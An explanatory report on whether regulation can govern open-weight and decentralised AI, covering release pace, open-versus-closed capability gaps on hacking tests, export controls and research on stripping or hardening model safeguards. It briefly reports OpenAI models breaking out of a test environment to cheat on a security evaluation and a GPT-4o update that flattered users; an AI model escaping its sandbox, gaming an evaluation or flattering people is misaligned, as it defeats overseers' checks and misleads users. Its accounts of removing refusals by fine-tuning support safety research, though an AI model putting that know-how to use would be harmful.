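# Can Regulation Govern Open-Weight and Decentralised AI Development?

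## Open weights, decentralised development and what it means to govern them

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose weights anyone may download, run and modify. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training that determine how it behaves, and they are stored in a file that people can copy like any other. Meta in the United States and DeepSeek and Alibaba in China have released open-weight models. OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude are closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service or a licensed host. Several startups are trying to decentralise development by training models over the internet on computers that many separate parties own.

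Governments have started to write rules for the most capable AI models, but many people doubt that such rules can work on open ones. They argue that the developers are too numerous, too scattered and too quick to regulate, and that nobody can recall a file that strangers have already copied. If they are right, it matters most for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Both "open" and "govern" have several meanings, and the doubts are much stronger for some of them than for others.

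### How developers make, release and run a model

A developer runs training code over a large body of data on specialised chips, and the code gradually adjusts the weights until the model predicts the data well. Engineers measure this work in FLOP, each of which is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Some laws set a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a legal duty applies. According to *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025), a paper on how long very large models can keep their lead, regulators concentrate on models above 10^25 FLOP in the European Union and above 10^26 in the United States.

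Frontier models, the most capable at a given time, are hard to train without being noticed. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, put the power demand of the largest runs at well above 100 megawatts, roughly what 80,000 households use. A site that uses this much power is a point of control, meaning a person, firm or physical good through which somebody can enforce a rule.

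Development usually continues after the weights are finished. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of data to change a model's behaviour, and it costs a small fraction of the original training run. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on medical notes. Developers also use fine-tuning to install part of their safeguards, the training and filters that make a model refuse harmful requests. Distillation trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. It needs only those answers, so it works on closed models too, but the stronger model must already exist.

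*Untangling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2026), a law-review article by an engineer and two law professors, lays out what happens when someone uses a model. The user's request passes through filters, code running on the chips applies the weights to it, and the system returns an answer and writes a log. With a closed model, all of this happens on the developer's side, so the developer can tighten a filter overnight or cut off a customer whose logs look alarming. Whoever downloads an open-weight model controls all of these steps. The filters and logs exist only if that user installs them, and further fine-tuning can weaken the refusals that the developer trained into the weights.

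### Four things people call "open"

The word "open" came to AI from software, where publishing the source code was enough to let people inspect a program, change it and share it. Nobel and colleagues think applying the word to AI in the same way is misleading. They describe an AI system as having eight components, often controlled by different parties: computing power, data, source code, weights, the system prompt (standing instructions sent to the model with each request), operational controls and records, the application people use, and the human labour behind the system. Each can be more or less open, and the openness of one limits how useful the openness of another is, so freely available weights are of little use to someone who cannot get the chips to run them.

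Four arrangements matter for governing, and people use "open AI" for every one of them.

The most common form of open release is to publish the weights and little else. Nobel and colleagues surveyed ten leading models, six of which had public weights. For five of those six (Alibaba's Qwen3, DeepSeek's R1, Google's Gemma 3, Meta's Llama 4 and xAI's Grok 1), the developers kept both the training data and the training code private. Users can run and alter these models but cannot rebuild them or check what they were trained on. Some licences also restrict use. DeepSeek released R1 under a permissive licence, but Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 lists prohibited uses and requires any company with more than 700 million monthly users to negotiate separate terms.

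A fully open-source model comes with its data and code as well as its weights, under terms that let anyone use, study, change and share them. Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B came closest in the survey, with its training code and part of its data open. The difference between open weights and fully open source matters a great deal to an auditor. It probably matters less to someone who wants to misuse a model, because access to the weights is what lets people repurpose it, as *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out. Full openness also shows rivals how to build the model, but they still have to pay for the computing.

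Community work on published models is a separate case. It includes the fine-tunes, tools and applications that thousands of people build on weights they did not train, and it is the part of open development that looks hardest to govern. Özcan and colleagues counted more than 200,000 text-generation models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, in July 2025. That count is a poor guide to who can build a frontier model, because the models vary so much in size. Among the ten most downloaded, the largest were about 400 times the size of the smallest. Some community projects also start inside companies. Nobel and colleagues describe companies that design a project in-house and only later hand it to a foundation. For example, the Agentic AI Foundation, which the Linux Foundation announced in December 2025, began with software from Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block.

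Decentralised training means training one model on computers that are owned by many separate parties and connected over the ordinary internet. It differs from multi-site training, which Kryś and colleagues call "distributed", in who controls the run. In multi-site training, a single company spreads one run across several data centres under its own control, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5. Both kinds benefit from methods that let distant machines exchange updates less often.

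Decentralised training also varies in degree. One server may still merge everybody's updates, or one organisation may still assign the work and monitor the machines. A peer-to-peer network needs neither, because the machines coordinate among themselves, check each other's work and replace members that drop out. Kryś and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no training protocol had fully achieved this, though at least one startup had made it a stated goal.

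None of this is necessarily connected to publishing weights. A network could train a model jointly and share it only with its members, and a company can train one alone and publish the weights.

### Hard cases

When one company trains a model and then publishes it, as Moonshot AI did with *Kimi K3*, the model's users are dispersed, but a single firm with employees and a computing bill made every decision that mattered until publication. Arguments about the impossibility of recalling published files therefore apply to such a model, but not arguments about scattered developers.

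Models trained by volunteers have so far been less decentralised than they look. Contributors across continents trained INTELLECT-1, but the startup Prime Intellect was behind the project, so a regulator who wanted to stop such a run would know whom to contact. If a true peer-to-peer run ever reached a serious scale, the regulator would have to deal with each contributor separately, in whatever country they lived.

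Suppose somebody downloads a published model, trains away its refusals over a weekend and uploads the result under a false name. The authorities may never find this person, but almost all of the model's capability came from the original training run, by a publicly known developer. The altered file also has to be on somebody's server for others to find it, and the host can take it down. How much a takedown helps depends on how many people have already copied the file.

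The oddest case is the open-source agent program, which lets a model plan steps and use tools such as a web browser. Its code can be entirely public while every step it takes depends on a call to a closed model. Nobel and colleagues note that such an open application inherits the limits of the closed model it relies on, and the company that runs the model can refuse to serve it. If someone changes the settings so that the program calls downloaded weights instead, that company is no longer involved, even though the code, licence and contributors are the same. A regulator therefore learns more from where the model runs than from whether the program is open.

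### What "govern" can mean

Regulators can try to prevent something outright or only to delay it. They can also set conditions, such as safety tests before publication, or hold somebody answerable afterwards through fines, lawsuits or a duty to report what went wrong. Prevention is the hardest of these to achieve, since a single failure anywhere defeats it, while holding somebody answerable is the easiest because it needs only one identifiable party within reach of a court.

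Actual laws tend to sit towards the modest end. According to Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, California's SB 53 requires developers who train models with more than 10^26 FLOP to be transparent about their work and report incidents, and forbids them from misleading people about catastrophic risk. Violations carry penalties of up to $1 million. The law sets conditions and holds developers answerable for meeting them, but it doesn't prevent any model from existing. Export controls on advanced chips are more ambitious, since they aim at delay. Nobel and colleagues observe that these controls can make a formally open model closed in practice to a foreign user who lacks the hardware to run it well.

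The categories overlap, because a condition that nobody can meet is in effect a ban. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would formally have set conditions. Nobel and colleagues argue that no developer of an open-weight frontier model could have met them, because they included duties after release and a developer cannot control copies that other people hold.

Whether anyone can govern Llama depends on the degree of control meant. Meta's licence prohibits military use, but Özcan and colleagues cite the alleged use of its models for Chinese military purposes as a sign that the prohibition has little effect. Meta could not prevent such use, and a court in California could do little about it. The licence's clause about companies with 700 million users is easier to enforce, because a company of that size has lawyers, assets and a reputation to protect, and will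 probably sign. A legislature could also require Meta to test its next model before publishing it, or fine Meta for lying about the tests, without anyone tracking down downloaded copies.

How much governance is enough depends on the harm. If a model helped someone make a dangerous pathogen, fining the developer two years later would do little good. Fraud, by contrast, has always been dealt with mostly by punishment after the fact. The answer also depends on marginal risk, the harm a model makes possible beyond what people could already do without it. Kryś and colleagues accept that governments may not need to intervene in decentralised AI at all if it stays well behind the frontier and good defences exist.

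### The argument in four premises

Set out in full, the case against regulation runs as follows.

1. Open developers produce capability faster than regulators can write and enforce rules.
2. Nobody can withdraw a published model or keep its safeguards in place.
3. Development is so dispersed that no one's compliance would suffice.
4. Open work can reach transformative AI.

Therefore regulation cannot govern whether or how transformative AI emerges from open work.

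In the conclusion, "whether" covers prevention and delay, and "how" covers conditions and answerability. The argument therefore has to rule out all four, and no single premise does.

The claim that regulation lags behind AI development is well supported. Özcan and colleagues see governance trailing capability, and in 2025 they found no commonly adopted standard for deciding when a developer should publish an advanced model's weights. But a slow legislature can write a rule for a whole category of models in advance. SB 53, for example, applies to models that nobody had trained when it passed. Slowness defeats such a rule only if the category becomes outdated, and *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* describes how this could happen. In its strategic model, returns to scale diminish, so the advantage of very large models over modest ones shrinks with time. If a modest model can eventually do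 what a giant one does, a compute threshold will miss it, and the paper suggests that regulators may have to look to data, algorithms and research breakthroughs instead.

The premise of permanence applies only after a model is published. A government that persuaded a developer to hold back a dangerous model would never need to recall it. The usual reply is that someone else would publish an equivalent model anyway. That may be true, but it means that much of the argument depends on dispersion.

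If AI development were completely dispersed, regulators could not govern it to any degree. The strongest version of this argument concerns decentralised training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that peer-to-peer training leaves "no single point of control that a regulator can target", and that frontier runs could stop being physically detectable within a decade. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) presents much the same prospect as a benefit. It argues that if developers can break training into pieces that suit consumer hardware, networks of small actors can build capable models, and the concentration of computing power that makes control possible disappears.

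Both claims are about how training could develop, not how it works today. Rahman notes that regulators can track a frontier-scale data centre by its power use and from satellite images. The worry is about developers who might manage without one. Kryś and colleagues add that exchanging updates less often changes how developers can use computing power without reducing how much they need, and that the largest companies can adopt any useful technique the decentralised projects invent. People arguing the point can also confuse adapting models with training them. The 200,000 models on Hugging Face show that adaptation is dispersed, but they are not evidence that the training of strong base models is dispersed, which the premise requires.

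The last premise is ambiguous, because open work might "reach" transformative AI before a closed laboratory does or some time after. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* lends some support to the second, weaker reading, since it describes frontier capability spreading until nearly everyone has it. On that reading, rules that bind closed laboratories would still have shaped how transformative AI first appeared, and governments would have had some time to prepare for the open version. The argument has its full force only if open work arrives first or soon after a closed laboratory.

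## Whether open developers move faster than regulators

People complained that law lags behind technology long before AI. A legislature has to notice a problem, collect evidence and agree on a text, and officials then have to write detailed rules, while engineers keep changing the technology. Lawyers call this the pacing problem, after a 2011 book on emerging technologies that Gary Marchant edited with two colleagues.

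David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, had already argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that regulators' slowness is only part of the problem. While a technology is young, people can change it easily but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so many firms and habits depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was a British royal commission of the 1900s on the motor car, which thought the most serious problem was the dust that cars threw up from untarred roads, so working faster would only have led it to regulate dust sooner.

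Collingridge advised preferring decisions that people can still correct once they know more. Publishing weights is a bad decision by that standard, because anyone may then have a copy of a file that only one firm held the day before. Most technologies become uncontrollable over decades, whereas an open-weight model does so on a date its developer chooses. Regulators can therefore target a specific event, the release, but they have little chance to learn from a mistake.

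### Google's "no moat" memo

The best-known claim that open developers move faster than everyone else came from a senior Google engineer, whom Fortune (2023) identified as Luke Sernau. In the spring of 2023 he told colleagues in a memo that neither Google nor OpenAI had a "moat", meaning a lasting advantage that keeps rivals out. The memo leaked that May, and Patel and Ahmad (2023) published it in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, adding that they disagreed with it.

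Sernau cited about seven weeks of events as evidence. Meta announced its LLaMA language models on 24 February 2023 without making the weights public, and somebody leaked the weights about a week later. By 12 March a programmer had LLaMA running, very slowly, on a Raspberry Pi, a credit-card-sized computer. A day later people could fine-tune it within hours on a single gaming graphics card, and on 18 March another programmer ran it at a useful speed on a MacBook. In mid-April a volunteer project released a chat model and the human feedback data behind it. In a comparison with ChatGPT, people preferred the volunteers' model 48.3% of the time.

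Much of this depended on two cheap techniques, LoRA (low-rank adaptation) and quantisation. LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a small correction to them. For a table of weights with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, which holds nearly 17 million numbers, LoRA can learn two thin tables, one 4,096 by 8 and the other 8 by 4,096, and multiply them to get a correction for the whole table. This means training only about 65,000 numbers. Sernau put the cost of a typical update at around $100. Quantisation stores each weight less precisely. A model with 13 billion weights takes up 26 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight but 6.5 gigabytes at four bits, which an ordinary laptop can hold.

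Scattered programmers can build infrastructure for a model faster than legislators can ask about it. On 6 June 2023, three months after the leak, the US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta's chief executive to ask how the company had assessed the risks of releasing LLaMA. By then, the tools for shrinking, running and retraining the model had been public for weeks.

But Sernau went much further. He expected small models that many people could improve quickly to overtake giant ones, and he doubted that customers would pay for a restricted model when a free one was about as good. Free models did get good enough for a lot of paid work. But *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), published in the same newsletter as Sernau's memo, put Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion, nearly all of it from people paying for restricted models.

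The best open models also turned out to be very large. The models Sernau highlighted had 13 billion parameters, the numbers that make up the weights. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, about 215 times as many. Moonshot published its weights on 27 July 2026, and Feng (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans*, described it as the largest open-weight model so far. Even at four bits per weight, it takes up 1.4 terabytes, far more than any laptop's memory.

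The memo's own timeline shows why. Most of the projects in it started from weights that Meta had paid to train, and at least one also used people's conversations with ChatGPT. The main exception was a set of models that Cerebras, a chip company, trained from scratch. Sernau saw the projects' dependence on Meta and called the company the "one clear winner". But he also described training new models from scratch as the hard path and advised Google to do less of it. Every leading model since then, open or closed, has come from training from scratch.

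### Who advances open AI

Companies train nearly all the strong base models that other people adapt. One of these companies is Z.ai, the Beijing developer of the GLM series. It listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 and was worth about $65 billion by July, on revenue of $105 million the year before, according to *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Alibaba, which makes Qwen, is one of the largest companies in China. *Red Lines* (2026), a report on Chinese AI and US national security, counts at least seven Chinese developers with formidable open-weight systems. In the United States the strongest open-weight model in December 2026 was Amazon's Ergo.

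Open-weight developers release models quickly. *Four weeks of open weights* (2026) lists 15 notable releases in the 29 days to 14 July 2026, from a voice model with 556 million parameters to a general-purpose model with 952 billion. A regulator with a small staff could keep track of that many releases.

The dispersed community produces models on a different scale. Hugging Face (2026) reported more than two million public models of all types by the end of 2025, and a later listing on the site shows 2,977,069. Most see little use. About half have fewer than 200 downloads each, while the 200 most popular account for 49.6% of all downloads.

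In the same data, developers with no company or institution behind them went from 17% of downloads before 2022 to 39% in 2025, while industry's share fell from around 70% to 37%. The figures come from *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), which matches Hugging Face's complete download history with labels for who made each model. This trend is weaker support for the first premise than it first appears because, according to Hugging Face, the newcomers mainly compress, adapt and redistribute base models. For example, somebody who downloads a compressed Qwen from a volunteer's page is using a model that Alibaba trained.

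Qwen also shows how fast that secondary work goes. Constellation Research quotes a later Hugging Face report that counts 151,448 models derived from Qwen, with 180 to 210 new ones a day through the first seven months of 2026. Unsloth, a community account, is the third-largest source of derivatives on the site, after Qwen and Google. It publishes compressed and fine-tuning-ready models, many of them built on Qwen. More companies released open models in 2025 than before, yet Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* found that fine-tuning had become more concentrated on the base models of five organisations: Qwen, Llama, Mistral, Google and DeepSeek.

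The community's work still matters. Compression affects who can afford to run a model, and an agent program can let a model that answers questions carry out long tasks. Hugging Face reports that fine-tuning often closes much of the gap between a small model and a frontier one on a specific task. A law that required officials to approve every derivative would fail within a day. But the community moves this fast because it skips the slow and expensive step of training a base model, and the firms that do this training release a new flagship every few months.

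### How far open models trail closed ones

So far, open developers have followed the frontier, which implies that they are not the faster party. Several groups have tried to measure how far behind they are.

The most detailed public estimate of how far open models trail closed ones at hacking comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI gives open and closed models the same tasks, finds the closed model whose results the open one matches, and counts the months between their release dates. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* applied this method to GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

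The test included 70 short problems, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher. The easiest suit a data analyst with little security knowledge, and the hardest require ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per problem, with up to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per attempt. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models from four months before it, and V4-Pro was five months behind.

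AISI also tested the models on a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". It has about 20 machines, and an attacker has to complete 32 steps in order, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. AISI's range of four to seven months comes from this result, and is down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

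AISI trusts the network result less because it rests on a smaller set of tests. A model that stalls partway may also have the hacking skill but be unable to sustain a long plan. The estimate may slightly understate what open models can do, since the testers made no special effort to get the best out of them, whereas a determined user would. AISI also cautioned that matching the closed models of February did not show whether open models could repeat the jump that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April.

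Z.ai's next model came close to doing so. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 could build complete, working attacks on software by itself, five months after Mythos Preview became the first model to do this. The researchers work at Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and might gain if governments came to fear open models. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry, of the research group Epoch AI, estimates a somewhat longer gap for the same model.

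Estimates differ more for general ability. CAISI has tested Chinese models across several fields. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, by the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026), uses an index that combines many benchmarks. For each open model, it measures the time from the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score to the day the open model's weights came out.

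| Source | Open model | Ability | Distance behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3 | General | 95 days |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 64 days |
| Raschka | Amazon Ergo | General | 175 days |

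Averages fall in the middle of this range. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) gives an average of about four months based on Epoch AI's data and 4.4 months based on its own analysis of the length of tasks that models can complete.

Broader measurements don't show a steady decline in the gap between open and closed models. In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, published in June, Dborin (2026) half-jokingly extended the trend on one popular index to the date when the gap would reach zero. When the same calculation covered 18 benchmarks, the average gap was flat, at just under five months. Raschka published on the day the gap was supposed to reach zero, and the best open model was still 93 days behind. In Raschka's longer record, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was only 71 days behind at its release in 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025.

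Kimi K3's rank depends on the test. When Moonshot announced the model in July 2026, Axios ran the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at building web pages in Arena, a public ranking. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, noted that it also came second on one general index and third on another, and that Moonshot said it "still trails the most powerful proprietary models".

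*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested the model on harder security work, including 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages inside the Chrome browser. At worst, such a flaw lets an attacker run any code they like on the victim's machine. The leading closed models achieved this for 20 of the 41 flaws on average, and Kimi K3 for none. On "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading US models and 11 for GLM-5.2.

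This sort of difference does not show up on older tests. GLM-5.2 and Mythos Preview scored almost the same on one of CAISI's sets of competition mathematics problems, at 98.6% and 99.5%. On a private test of rewriting programs in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Mythos Preview 80.1%. Cloutier and colleagues argue that every benchmark reflects the period when it was written, so a single set of benchmarks is a poor way to track the gap over several years.

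All of these figures probably understate the gap between open and closed models, because they are measured from a closed model's release, and laboratories have stronger models that they haven't released. One came to light by accident in July 2026, when OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems to cheat on a security evaluation. Uren reports that one of them was an unreleased model more capable than OpenAI's best public one. Chinese firms presumably have unreleased models too, but these don't count as open until their developers publish them.

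### Release dates and legal dates

The European Union's AI Act is the usual example of slow law. The European Commission's proposal of April 2021 had no specific rules for general-purpose models such as GPT-4. Negotiators added these rules later, and the Act entered into force in August 2024. Duties for developers of general-purpose models began in August 2025, more than four years after the proposal, and the Commission could fine those developers only from August 2026.

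The duties for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, were also due to start that month. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment taking effect that month had postponed them to December 2027, and had postponed the duties for AI inside regulated products to August 2028. The main reason was that the technical standards companies needed for compliance were not ready.

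Comparing the pace of model releases with the EU's delay to its high-risk duties is a little misleading, because those duties depend on what an organisation does with AI. A bank that screens loan applicants with Qwen will have the same duties as one that uses GPT, whichever version is current. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 less than two months after releasing GLM-5.2, and at that rate it could release eight more models during the 16 months by which the EU postponed the first group of these duties. The delay leaves applicants unprotected for longer, but the new models won't make the duties out of date.

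Governments can also act quickly when they already have the power. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular item and takes effect without new regulation. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), no government department had used export controls on AI models in this way before.

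The letter barred every foreign national from accessing Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. It arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company decided that it could comply only by switching both models off for all customers, and Fortune (2026) reported that it did so late that day.

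The government acted quickly, but by Anthropic's account its letter gave no details of the security concern, and the evidence behind it was a narrow way around Fable's safeguards that exposed only minor, known flaws. Anthropic is not neutral, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* noted that the government had not published the order, so outsiders could not judge it. Commerce withdrew the directive on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*. If the order was a mistake, customers needlessly lost access to Fable for 18 days, but the government could reverse it, which Collingridge would have approved of.

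The letter worked because both models were closed. If Anthropic had published the weights on the Thursday, an order on the Friday would have come too late. Regulators can therefore do far more about an open-weight model in the hours before publication than in the months afterwards.

Testers usually have some time before a model's weights are published, because developers often choose to leave a gap. Moonshot put Kimi K3 online as a service on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. AISI and CAISI released their joint assessment on 23 July, four days before the weights, but it was preliminary, and Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited which tests they could run. Z.ai gave more warning with GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company would hold the weights back for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls,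 because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. Testers can evidently keep pace with releases, but in both cases they lacked the authority to make the developer wait for the results.

### Which rules need to keep pace

A rule that names particular models needs constant revision. A list drawn up in June 2026 with GLM-5.2 at the top would have been out of date in August. Compute thresholds last longer, but they also become outdated because developers keep finding ways to achieve the same capabilities with less compute.

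Like SB 53, a rule about capability can cover future models, but it doesn't have to rely on a count of computation. If a law required developers to obtain an independent safety review before publishing any model that can complete "The Last Ones" unaided, legislators would not need to amend it when Moonshot or Z.ai released a new model.

The details of the test would be hard to settle. Kimi K3 completed the simulated attack in one run out of ten, while the best closed models did so in six or seven. The law would cover Kimi K3 if it counted a single success, but not if it required success in half the runs. Someone also has to decide how many tokens a model may use and allow for what the community will add, because a model that just fails the test in July may pass it in September with a better agent program. Any fixed test will also become too easy in time. A technical agency with the power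 to change its tests should make these decisions, because a legislature that wrote them into the statute would bring back the problem it was trying to avoid.

A law of this kind must be in force before the first open-weight model crosses the threshold. The public record suggests that this happens several months after a closed model crosses it. Judging by the AI Act, a parliament that began drafting when the closed model appeared would finish years too late. An agency that already had the power to test a model and delay its publication would have time to use that power, at least against developers within its reach.

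## Why a published model cannot be recalled, and whether safeguards can survive release

A power to delay publication is only worth having if publication cannot be undone. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and restored the old version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users and encouraged self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI published in August 2025. People download it from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. If somebody found a similar fault in it, OpenAI could publish a corrected version but couldn't make anyone switch.

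### What the developer gives up

According to AISI, once a model's weights are public, its developer permanently loses the powers that a closed developer has, such as monitoring users and correcting or withdrawing the model. The developer still controls its own service, but that doesn't affect downloaded copies.

Many users don't want published models to be recallable. AISI counts it as a benefit that the provider of an open model can't change or withdraw it. A hospital that has built its records system around a downloaded model, for example, doesn't want a company abroad to be able to turn it off. Any mechanism for recalling published models would therefore remove one of the main reasons for choosing open models.

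Losing the logs makes it harder to study the effects of open models, as well as to catch individual offenders. Casper and colleagues point out that researchers struggle to find out how far these models have spread, what people do with them and what harm results. This makes Collingridge's problem worse, because the developer can't correct the decision to publish and may not learn that it was a mistake.

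Publishing a model can also weaken other companies' safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that attackers may use an open-weight model to look for flaws in similar closed models, which are harder to study directly because their providers monitor use.

### How easily refusals come off

A model's refusals, unlike filters, are part of what users download. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested how well those refusals survive nine kinds of tampering. The tests covered 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, including five that other researchers had hardened against tampering. Answers to harmful requests were scored from 0 to 1, with higher scores for fuller and more convincing compliance. An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning, because a compliant model that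 has lost its abilities is of little use to a criminal. Every one of the 21 models scored above 0.74 after at least one attack. Two larger models, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, resisted no better, though the team tested them less thoroughly.

Users can also weaken safeguards by accident. In the same experiments, fine-tuning on harmless material made models more likely to comply with harmful requests, so a hospital that fine-tunes a model on its medical notes may unknowingly make it less likely to refuse such requests.

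*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reviews the experiments on removing safeguards and calls safety training "shallow and cheaply reversible" once the weights are available. In an early case, researchers removed the safeguards from a Llama 2 model with 70 billion parameters for under $200 of computing. Most people don't need to do this themselves. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report thousands of models on Hugging Face whose safeguards have already been removed, including hundreds of versions of gpt-oss.

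Some developers release models with weak safeguards, which leaves little to remove. When AISI tested DeepSeek's V4-Pro on hacking problems, the model occasionally refused, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times. UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to attack software and networks.

Safeguards that an expert can remove may still be worth including. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), an economic model of open release, treats them as worthwhile if the opportunistic misuse they deter outweighs the trouble they cause defenders and any other benefit lost. Somebody acting on a whim may give up at the first refusal. But the copies on Hugging Face with the safeguards already removed probably weaken this deterrent, because downloading one takes no more skill than downloading the original.

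### Training a model to resist modification

One way to make safeguards last is to train the model against simulated attempts to remove them. The best-known method of this kind is TAR, which *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* introduced in 2024. TAR repeatedly simulates an attacker's fine-tuning, then adjusts the original weights to make the simulated attack less effective. The paper presented TAR as the first method to withstand its rigorous tests.

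TAR has done much worse in other people's tests. When Hossain and colleagues attacked a model that TAR's developers had hardened, its worst score was 0.12 lower than that of the unprotected model. But the hardened model had already lost much of its ability before the attack, scoring about 0.18 on the general test compared with 0.45 for the original. Part of the drop came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers. The team also applied TAR and six other defences to three models. Some did well against a deliberately weak attack (Booster, for example, cut a Qwen model's harm score from 0.56 to 0.07), but none withstood the full-strength attacks.

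This pattern is common enough that developers' own figures should be treated with suspicion. According to Hossain and colleagues, papers proposing a defence often report that it survives thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps (a step is one update of the weights after a batch of examples). When other researchers attack the same defences, the best of them last several hundred steps. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives the same figure.

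*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical reason to expect more failures. Fine-tuning is like walking downhill on a surface whose height is the model's error. If the surface's greatest curvature is L, the longest safe step is about 1/L, because a longer one may overshoot the valley. A defender who increases this curvature therefore forces an attacker to take more, smaller steps.

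Their own defence, SpecDef, takes this to an extreme. It multiplies the largest components of a few tables of weights by, for example, 10,000, then adds a layer that cancels the change. The model's answers stay the same, but the curvature becomes so great that ordinary fine-tuning wrecks the model instead of retraining it. This worked on language models with 8 and 20 billion parameters.

Rosati and colleagues then proved that an attacker who understands the method can undo it, along with a broad class of defences that slow training in the same way. The attacker has to train a larger model, but the computation needed rises only in proportion to the model's size. Doubling the size is enough to reduce a component of 10,000 to its square root, 100, and tripling it reduces the component to about 22. These defences may still prevent accidents, but a determined attacker with a moderate budget can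 get around them.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

All of these methods start with a model that has already learned the dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) suspected that this was the weakness and tried to prevent the model from learning the material.

The researchers drew up a list of terms from 24,453 documents on biology relevant to biological threats. A program then searched the training data for documents containing at least two of the terms, and flagged about 8% of the total. In the stricter version of the experiment, the team discarded all of them. In the other version, a small classifier trained on expert-labelled examples picked out harmless documents to keep in the last phase of training. The filtering added less than 1% to the computation.

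The team trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without the filter. They then tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of harmless knowledge used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. The test is easy to game, since always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, so they removed questions that other models could guess from the options alone. They also used a version that doesn't show the options together. On that version the filtered models did no better than chance, while their knowledge of other subjects wasn't reduced.

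The team then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The models resisted relearning it throughout, more than ten times as long as the best earlier defences had lasted. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not restore the knowledge either.

The attack was still small. It took about 17 hours on two data-centre chips and used less than 0.06% as much text as the original training. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps could run a few thousand more at little extra cost. They think good material would be harder to get than computing power, because producing the WMDP tests and data cost more than $200,000.

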